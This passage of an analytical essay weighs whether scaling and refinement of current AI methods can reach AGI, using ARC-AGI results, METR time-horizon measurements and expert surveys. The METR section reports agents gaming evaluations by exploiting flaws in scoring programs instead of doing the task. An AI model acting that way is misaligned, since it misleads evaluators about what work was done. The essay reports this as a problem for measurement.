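| Language | 700 million tokens in 20 years | 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 | 21,000 |
| StarCraft II | At most 23 years of play | 60,000 years of self-play for AlphaStar | 2,600 |
| Driving | 50 supervised hours, or about 1,500 miles | Over 200 million miles for Waymo | 130,000 |

The language estimate assumes a person hears or reads 150 words a minute for eight hours every day. The figures for StarCraft II, a strategy game, come from Bouchard's *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* (2025), which deliberately exaggerates the human total by assuming that a professional has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. The driving comparison comes from Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, whose author needed 50 supervised hours to be eligible for a licence in Florida. The conversion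 to miles assumes an average speed of 30 miles an hour.

These ratios overstate the gap in learning ability. Waymo's total includes miles that its cars drove after they were good enough to carry passengers, so it doesn't measure how much driving they needed in order to learn. But it also leaves out billions of miles in simulation, which would widen the gap. A teenager also begins driving lessons after some sixteen years of seeing, moving around and watching other people drive. AlphaStar had studied recorded human games before its self-play, but it knew nothing about the rest of the world. Even so, no reasonable correction would come close to removing a gap of several thousandfold.

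Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, regards this as the central problem. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". He divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thinks scale is now so large that the field must go back to research, "just with big computers". His opinion carries weight because he helped start the age of scaling with the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012. But both he and Amodei, who is confident in scaling, hold views that fit the businesses they have chosen.

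Whether the inefficiency matters depends on how much data exists. If a hundred thousand times more practice produces a good driver, Waymo can do that training once and copy the result to every car. Bouchard points to work where this is impossible. There are hardly any recordings of psychotherapy sessions or private negotiations, and some factory tools appear in no videos. The task can also change before the system has learned it. A StarCraft player who meets a surprising strategy can adjust within a few games, whereas AlphaStar would have needed new training.

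Patel gives the example of a biologist who told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that image classification is a standard problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel answers that a lab won't build a training pipeline for its particular way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task. It wants a worker who can learn from a short explanation.

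### Is pre-training like evolution?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, would replace imitation of human text with learning from experience. As Patel, who has interviewed him, describes the view in his conversation with Karpathy, an animal starts life without labelled data or even language and makes sense of the world by observing and acting. On this view, an AI system should be able to do the same from raw sensory data, without millions of years' worth of reading. Sutton also wrote the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods which use a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge. Supporters of scaling often cite it, but someone can accept the lesson and still think, as Sutton does, that language models are the wrong general method.

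Karpathy replied in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, too soon to have learned how through trial and error. Most of that ability came from evolution. He called pre-training a "crappy evolution", a practical substitute that gives a network enough built-in knowledge for later learning to succeed.

Karpathy's own experience supports this. In OpenAI's early years, he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It started from scratch and learned by trial and error, so it almost never reached a reward, and the project failed. Developers now start such agents from language models, and the same kind of training works much better. Pre-training therefore seems to make later learning far more efficient.

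The same point applies to examples in a prompt. In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, Chang (2026) showed models two sums in which the minus sign meant addition, such as 7 − 4 = 11. Every leading model he tested then answered 11 to 8 − 3. Chang compares this to a four-year-old who learns what a cat is from three or four labelled photographs, after four years of looking at the world. On this view, we should compare pre-training with evolution and childhood combined, and compare the number of examples a trained model needs with the number an adult needs.

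Patel objects that evolution can't have stored much knowledge. Human DNA contains about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in the brain, so evolution must have produced a compact way of learning, whereas pre-training stores facts. Karpathy partly agrees, but thinks pre-training produces both knowledge and general problem-solving ability, and that the knowledge may even hinder the models. When he was writing the chatbot program nanochat in 2025, coding models kept trying to replace his own routine for coordinating several processors with the standard one, which was common in their training data. He would like to remove much of the memorised knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

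The comparison with evolution explains why pre-training needs so much text, but it doesn't explain how models learn afterwards. Reinforcement learning rewards every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns. Karpathy compares this to "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would rarely make hundreds of attempts at one problem, and would review a successful one to see which parts had helped. Researchers have begun to imitate this kind of review. If it works, scoring the steps of an attempt more accurately would only refine the current method, but a model that learned mainly from its own analysis of its mistakes would arguably be using a new one.

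The success so far, learning from a few examples in a prompt, counts as execution because it emerged from larger pre-training runs without a change of method aimed at it. Sutton hopes for a single algorithm that learns everything from raw experience, which would be a new framework, but Karpathy isn't sure that one exists. Patel is most concerned about a possibility between these, in which models learn quickly from a prompt and slowly through their weights, and no refinement combines the two kinds of learning.

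### LeCun's alternative to predicting tokens

LeCun makes the compounding-error argument against language models, but his larger objection is that they learn about the world by predicting text. He wants systems that plan by predicting the consequences of actions. A good world model might also improve sample efficiency, because a system that can simulate actions could need less real experience.

Predicting video is harder than predicting text in one important respect. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token, but there are far too many possible next frames to do the same for video. If a car passes some trees, the exact movement of each leaf is unpredictable and usually irrelevant. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids predicting such details.

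1. The system hides part of a video clip.
2. An encoder turns the visible part into vectors, which can describe its content without recording every pixel.
3. A second encoder turns the complete clip into vectors, including those for the hidden part.
4. A predictor tries to produce the vectors of the hidden part from those of the visible part.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to bring the predicted vectors closer to the actual ones.

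If the encoders gave every clip the same vector, the prediction would always be perfect, but the system would have learned nothing. Meta's video version of JEPA prevents this collapse in practice by setting the second encoder's weights to a slow-moving average of the first encoder's weights, instead of adjusting them directly by gradient descent.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned in this way from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms to predict how a given movement would change the scene. For each task, the robot receives a picture of the goal. The system predicts the results of many possible series of movements and chooses the series whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The robot makes the first movement, then the system observes the scene again and repeats the process. Transformer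 reports that the robot could move specific objects on command without having seen them before.

The 62 hours are close to a learner driver's 50, and they also came after a great deal of watching. This supports the idea that a system can learn to act from little data if it has already learned how the world behaves. But moving objects around a table is far easier than driving through a city, and a million hours of video is more than a century's worth.

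LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop this approach. The company wants to build world models that can predict the effects of actions in general, including abstract ones. An office worker planning to enter a new market, for example, breaks the goal into steps and then into smaller steps. Supporters of world models suspect that language models are unreliable at such long tasks because they lack a good enough model of cause and effect. AMI Labs still has to show that world models can handle these tasks. The robot demonstration came from LeCun's time at Meta, and planning with learned world models has so far been limited to fairly short, specific tasks.

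V-JEPA 2 uses transformers for both its encoders and the predictor used in robot control. The encoders are vision transformers, which treat small patches of video much as a language model treats tokens. LeCun's best-known robot result is therefore evidence against the need to replace the transformer, though it supports his case for replacing next-token prediction. A JEPA would be a new framework, as defined here, if AGI needed one at its core, but a new method if developers only had to attach it to a language model as a planning tool.

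World models also don't have to follow LeCun's design. Google DeepMind announced at the start of 2025 that it would build very large generative models that simulate the world. World Labs, founded by the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, works on models that generate three-dimensional scenes. Developers already use generated worlds to train self-driving cars, and could also use them to train language-model agents. That use would extend the multimodality that McGrew counts as part of the existing approach. Language models have also formed complex internal representations while learning to predict text, and they are getting better at breaking long tasks into steps. To show that a separate world model is necessary, its supporters would have to find tasks on which it succeeds and language models trained on comparable data fail.

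### Symbols and specialists

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules, logic or databases of facts. Marcus has long argued for them because he thinks a reliable system needs to represent facts and rules explicitly, so that it can apply them to cases unlike those in its training. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, is developing Hyperon, in which neural networks, logical inference and an evolutionary search for programs share a store of knowledge. If AGI depended on a system like Hyperon, the core would be a new framework, and the language model would be one of several components.

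Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) stay closer to current practice in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*. They argue that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, which already have precise systems of concepts. They propose first building such systems for other fields, as maps of facts and relations or as rules in formal logic. A program could then use these systems to generate reliable problems for training small models as experts in single fields. A coordinating model would send a question about a new drug, for example, to one model that specializes in law and another that specializes in biochemistry.

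A simpler explanation than theirs is that computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, so reinforcement learning works best in those fields. The two explanations lead to similar advice, since a precise description of biochemistry would let computers check some answers in that field too. Using symbolic knowledge to produce better training data would refine existing methods. Some combinations of neural and symbolic methods already work well, such as AlphaGeometry, in which a neural network suggests steps and a symbolic program makes the logical deductions.

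### Would a team of agents be enough?

Some researchers think the next step is to change how systems use language models, rather than the models themselves. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that groups of specialised agents are a better route to AGI than one ever larger model. If the best parameters for law differ from those for chemistry, a single model must compromise between them. To support this mathematically, they compare how errors shrink as the number of training examples, N, grows. For a single model they use N^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions of the whole problem. For K specialists they use K × N^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the hardest task. With a million examples, D = 20, d = 5 and K = 4, these expressions equal 0.50 for the single model and 0.25 for the specialists.

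The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the system always sends a question to the right specialist and that the single model can't discover the simpler structure of the separate tasks. A large network might discover that structure, especially if it is a mixture of experts. The argument also leaves out the benefit of learning many subjects together, which is one of the main reasons general models have succeeded.

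Chang agrees with LeCun that language models alone aren't enough, but thinks the missing part is a layer of coordination above them. This layer would bring in the relevant knowledge, check whether a conclusion follows from its stated reasoning, keep a record of commitments so that the system can revise them, and decide when to stop or refuse. He says a world model would give a system more patterns to draw on but wouldn't determine which ones matter. He also claims that longer reasoning doesn't provide this control, and reports that later GPT-5 models accepted users' mistaken suggestions more often as they became more capable. That is a reason to check a model's answers independently, but it doesn't rule out fixing the fault with better training.

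Systems like these would mostly count as refinement, since they connect existing models to memory, tools and checkers without a new training principle. The million-step Tower of Hanoi solution shows how much reliability this can add. But every agent still has fixed weights, and anything learned in one session can reach another only through written records or further training. Patel's saxophone students already coordinate this way, by passing on notes. Coordination would be enough if the skills AGI needs can be written down, or if ordinary retraining can supply the rest.

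## What do tests on unfamiliar and long tasks show?

Sutskever's complaint that models generalize much worse than people is hard to check with ordinary exams. A model has usually been trained on thousands of similar questions, so a high score may only mean that it can recombine solutions it has already seen. Tasks unlike anything in the training data are a better test, because a system limited to recombination ought to fail them. Long tasks are useful for a similar reason, since anyone who works on a project for a week keeps running into problems that nobody prepared them for.

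### Chollet's idea of intelligence

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, skill at a single task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II very well, but it needed an enormous amount of practice, which counts against it by Chollet's standard.

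Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this efficiency. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public task, the first grids contain green lines on a black background, and the second grids are the same except that the black areas completely enclosed by the lines are yellow. Each task has its own rule, and solving it requires only basic notions such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside.

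*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds for an average task. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and pays prizes for solving them. Computers did much worse for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In the 2024 competition, test-time training reached 53.5%. Making language models larger helped little, and models without reasoning still did poorly in March 2026.

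In June 2024, Chollet told Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He blamed the company for ending the open publication of frontier research and for starting a rush into language models that left little room for other ideas. He said this three months before o1-preview came out, so he was judging models that had not been trained to reason. The foundation now calls reasoning at the time of use the key innovation that first let language-model systems handle new problems.

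ARC-AGI-1 therefore supports the breakthrough side's account of past progress. For five years, scaling pre-training barely improved scores on the test, and then a new method improved them substantially. This doesn't mean that the next hard test will also require a new method.

### The second test and its contamination

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in one task. People took about five minutes on average, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained members of the public solved every task. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 90.4% for Anthropic's model of that name.

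The foundation doubts that better reasoning explains the whole rise. The private tasks resembled the public ones, so a developer could have a model invent and solve similar tasks, check the answers with a program, and train on the correct solutions. After millions of such tasks, a new one would usually resemble something the model had practised. The foundation believes this happened, perhaps unintentionally. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the number 3 with green and 6 with magenta. ARC's files use the same colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

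This shows that the model had seen ARC data, which is unsurprising because ARC's public tasks had been online since 2019. It doesn't show how much of the score came from practice, but a score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 is no longer strong evidence that a system can handle unfamiliar tasks.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, tu93, the player moves through a maze and has to discover how to deal with guards and moving patrols. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Only 25 games are public, and the designers deliberately made the private ones different. The foundation's technical lead for the games said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that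 laboratories could train on the private games if they leaked.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here h is the number of actions a typical successful human player took, and a is the number the system took. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A system that finished only the first of five levels in every game, using about 3.7 times as many actions as a person, would score 0.5% overall.

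That was close to the best result at release, which was 0.50% by Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this describes people collectively. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

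The record then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. With different software around it, Astra scored 99.9%.

### Why one model has two scores

A harness is the software that manages a model's tools, memory and context during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes it chooses to write, but it loses the rest of its reasoning between actions. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning and applies compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning.

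| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory made far more difference than the effort setting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and effort set to "none" than at maximum effort without the adapter. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses.

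In July, OpenAI had complained that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The setup also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Chollet largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he calls general settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test, but he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test.

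Good evidence supports that distinction. Researchers built a harness after seeing three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on others. With the harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. On the public games, a program can score 100% by replaying human moves. So the 99.95% that Strands Agents claims for Opus 5 with its own harness means little unless it comes from private games.

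The adapter seems to give the fairer comparison between Astra and people, because a human player doesn't forget the reason for each move as soon as they have made it. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and it also tests whether a model can select what is worth writing down. Astra scored lower there, which resembles the trouble Patel had with Claude Code's session summaries.

Both memory features are refinements, since neither changes the principles of training. If the adapter score is the right one, better handling of context closed most of a gap that had looked like a failure to learn. But a game takes a person about 20 minutes at most, while an employee has to retain lessons for months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes carrying lessons from one level to the next as continual learning. That is a broad use of the term, since Astra can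 do this within its context and with its weights frozen.

### What the foundation concluded

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need to explore much more than people, even in games the systems solved. Instead, the best systems tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person.

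Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand, along with the positions of objects and its planned moves. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced and that the player was carrying nothing. These notes resemble the explicit world model that critics say language models lack, although they cover only a small, perfectly predictable world.

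ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim that it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Astra was also around 20 times as expensive as human testers. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set, while testers received about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows five times the cost of human labour. If prices keep falling as fast as Epoch AI estimates, the difference in cost could disappear within a year.

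### General ability or practice at puzzle games?

Developers knew the format of ARC-AGI-3 by the time they finished the models that did well on it, so they could have trained on similar games without seeing the private ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on this by Guanghan Ning, who maintains a private set of puzzle games called Witness.

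On Witness, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It scored 43.4, level with two rivals. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought these results were consistent with training on data specific to the genre, though his test couldn't show what data Anthropic had used.

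Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one bad result on an unusual game might be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while doing much worse overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by a smaller amount. He expects interactive puzzles to develop as programming did, where models first mastered narrow tests and then became useful for a much wider range of work.

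The most likely explanation is a mixture of practice on similar games and some general improvement. Practice would explain why the gain was largest on the most famous test, and general improvement would explain why it also appeared on a private one. The same check on Astra would be more informative because its score is much higher.

Targeted training doesn't count against the execution view if developers can repeat it for every important kind of work. The foundation doubts they can. It argues that reasoning models do well where the base model already knows the field and a program can check the answers exactly, and that extending them to each new field takes expensive data and checkers. It also argues that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field in this way. That overstates the case, because being good at chess doesn't make someone a good surgeon, but an intelligent adult can usually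 start learning a new job without anyone first building many practice versions of it.

### Measuring tasks by their length

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley whose name stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, measures progress by how long a task would take a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its main set contains over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. In terms of task length t, the curve can be written as

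P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is H divided by 4^(1/b). If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

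The table combines figures from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, with METR's later results.

| Model | Released or evaluated | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

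METR's original March 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace has since increased. On a larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

By then the strongest models were becoming hard to measure. Fitting the curve requires both tasks that a model can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. The confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the result for Mythos Preview is a lower bound.

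Cheating made measurement even harder. An agent can exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, and METR has people review suspicious runs. Counting a cheating run as a failure may underestimate a model that could have done the work honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published three values that depended on how it scored cheating, and it did not consider them robust.

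*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises press reports that models such as Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. The longer tasks have therefore not shown a plateau.

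### How much of a job does the horizon cover?

METR cautions that a person doing a two-hour task on its chart is more like a new contractor than an employee who already knows the project. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and AI agents did worse on messier tasks. They also did substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

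Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that these limits make the chart almost useless for predicting when AI might replace knowledge workers. He notes that the tasks involve no cooperation or competition with others, and that they rarely require economical use of resources or include penalties for mistakes. He also objects that the human times come from a small, biased sample, which makes the length of the horizons uncertain. This is a weaker objection to the trend, because if every human time were twice as long, all the horizons would double but the doubling time would stay the same.

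In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls a 50% success rate a low bar and says that there is no evidence about rates of 95% or 99%. METR answers this kind of criticism by saying that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and that measuring 99% would require many more tasks. The 50% figure is easy to misread as an even chance on each task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the last group, and someone who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on it completely for those.

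The most direct challenge comes from records of real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how often AI completes tasks for their own staff. He estimates that the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time is about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend with the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a length 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied.

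Part of this gap arises because the task lengths are based on how long different people take. METR has estimated that an expert who knows the area may work up to ten times faster than its testers. If so, a task that METR lists as 160 minutes might take an OpenAI researcher 16. That would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four, and the messiness of real requests could plausibly explain the rest. The slower growth is harder to explain, but the data cover only a few months at one company.

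### Where systems still do poorly

METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These are small tests from one organisation, and experts can disagree about what is useful. Even so, it is striking that systems that can complete a week's programming didn't design one evaluation the researchers found useful.

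AI systems also remain unreliable at ordinary computer work. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for Astra, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra still fell more than a quarter short of a full score, on work that Brockman's "jagged" AGI would be expected to do. But the score and the speed are both improving, so this looks more like a gap that refinement can close.

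### What the two sides had predicted

People on the execution side can cite METR's trend as a forecast that was, if anything, too low. The best model of early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have brought that to about seven hours by November 2026, but METR now reports a working week. More ambitious forecasts have done worse. In the original *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project predicted that systems would by now be doing tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks by more than a factor of 100.

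People who think AGI needs new breakthroughs have also made poor predictions. In August 2025, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) opened with "New ideas still needed." About a year later, a language model matched people on the finished test. The foundation could still have been right, because OpenAI doesn't publish Astra's full design and training, either of which may contain a new idea. But no outsider has identified one, and retained reasoning and compaction are not new ideas of that kind.

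Marcus credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers, and sees that progress as support for neurosymbolic AI. That explanation may hold for programming agents, but it fits ARC-AGI-3 less well, because ARC Prize gave Astra no code interpreter in either of the two main harnesses. Astra did use symbols, but it invented them and wrote them as ordinary text.

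An earlier judgment by Marcus has held up better. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), he and Ernest Davis ridiculed the claim that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest tasks longer than an hour. METR's clean software tasks can't settle that claim, but Naam's figures for real work suggest it was premature.

Results are strongest on tasks with a definite answer and weakest on tasks that depend on judgment. Someone who expects execution to be enough can reply that judgment is the next thing to train, as interactive puzzles were in early 2026. But judgment is difficult to train because feedback is hard to get, as it is for other work that a program can't check.

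## What do researchers and forecasters believe, and how reliable are they?

The tests leave room for both views, so people on each side often appeal to expert opinion. The figure they quote most comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society of AI researchers. In a survey for its March 2025 report on the future of the field, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

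### Who answered AAAI's question

Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, chose 24 experienced researchers to write the report, which they did between summer 2024 and spring 2025. They also wanted the wider membership's opinion, and 475 people responded to a survey (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

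The 76% probably describes far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. Reasoning, for example, was chosen by 55% of respondents, and embodied AI (robots and other systems with a body) by 31%. The percentages in the chapter on AI agents, such as 68.86% and 54.49%, are consistent with 167 respondents. If the AGI theme was about as popular as these, between 150 and 260 people answered the question.

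AAAI members decided for themselves whether to take the survey and then whether to answer its questions on AGI, so the results may be biased. With a random sample, even 150 answers would be enough to establish a majority, since the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who chaired AAAI's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, warns readers about the same self-selection bias in his own results, which came from the 36% who chose his theme.

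Accounts of the survey have often made it sound broader or more specific than it was. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* attributes the result to 76% of all 475 researchers and describes it as doubt about systems that predict the next word. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also treats it as a result about language models. Fortune (2025) cites it alongside LeCun's remark that scaling up LLMs won't lead to human-level AI, and says most academics in the field seem to agree with him. The survey's phrase "current AI approaches" covers more than language models, so a respondent who thought LLMs were a dead end might still have had hopes for another existing approach.

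### Why the 76% doesn't measure doubt about execution

The bigger problem is that AAAI asked only about scaling, whereas the execution view also relies on refinement. Someone who gave scaling alone a 5% chance and scaling with refinement a 70% chance would be among AAAI's 76%, despite thinking the execution view was probably right. Even McGrew might have answered "unlikely", given his view of pre-training.

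Some respondents may have read "scaling up" loosely and included refinement in it. Their answers would then express doubt about the execution view, but readers can't tell from the published percentage how many respondents did this. The survey is therefore good evidence that few of the AAAI members who answered believed scaling alone would be enough for AGI, but it shows little about what they thought of scaling combined with refinement.

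The answers are also old. OpenAI released its first reasoning model while the panel was working on the report, so respondents had at most a few months to see what reinforcement learning could add. The chapter on factual accuracy describes the field as of December 2024, when the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic correctly answered fewer than half the questions on a test of simple facts.

Another AAAI question bears more directly on whether something basic is missing. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, such as explicit logic and rules. Taken literally, that would require a new framework. But it's unclear what "half" means. A language model that writes a program and runs it might count as mostly neural, because a network wrote the program, or as mostly symbolic,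 because the program produced the answer.

AAAI also asked respondents how to make models more factual, and 73% rated research on new neural-network architectures as important or very important, a slightly higher share than for any other remedy. However, respondents could consider this research important without thinking that AGI depends on it.

Not everyone who wrote the report thought that something basic was missing. The chapter on embodied AI, chaired by Alan Mackworth, suggests that researchers may already have "some (or most?) of the building blocks" for robots with broad human-level abilities. It identifies no intrinsic obstacle so far, even though many critics of language models expect the obstacles to be greatest in robotics.

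### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The closest thing to a newer poll is a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed repeatedly since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Connacher Murphy and colleagues, describes the panel's 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events.

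In the panel's eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in the demanding sense described earlier, which leaves out physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100. The institute then asked when it would arrive, assuming it did so before 2100. The last column of the table multiplies the experts' answers by 80% to remove that assumption.

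| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The experts' overall chance of AGI therefore reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, later than their median date of 2050. This estimate is approximate because the medians come from separate questions, and no single panellist may have given all of them. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

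Strictly speaking, panellists were predicting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Someone who expected AGI in 2035 but thought other experts would take ten years to accept it should have answered 2045.

Panellists in the same wave were also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, which is closer to the dispute over execution. A panellist who named electricity as the main obstacle would not be faulting current methods, but one who named continual learning might be. The institute's summary doesn't include the answers.

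### Surveys, prediction sites and scenarios

AI Impacts, a research group, has run much larger surveys of AI researchers several times since 2016. In 2023 it asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to outperform people at every task. Overall, they estimated a 50% chance of this by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier.

Anyone can submit and update a forecast on Metaculus. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, says that the site's AGI forecasts moved from about 50 years away to about five years away by 2025, even for the version of the question that includes robotics. In July 2026, Metaculus showed October 2032 for that version, a little later than the report's figure implies, and August 2028 for an easier version that it calls weakly general AI.

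| Forecasters | What they were forecasting | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2026 | Weakly general AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | General AI, including robotics | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
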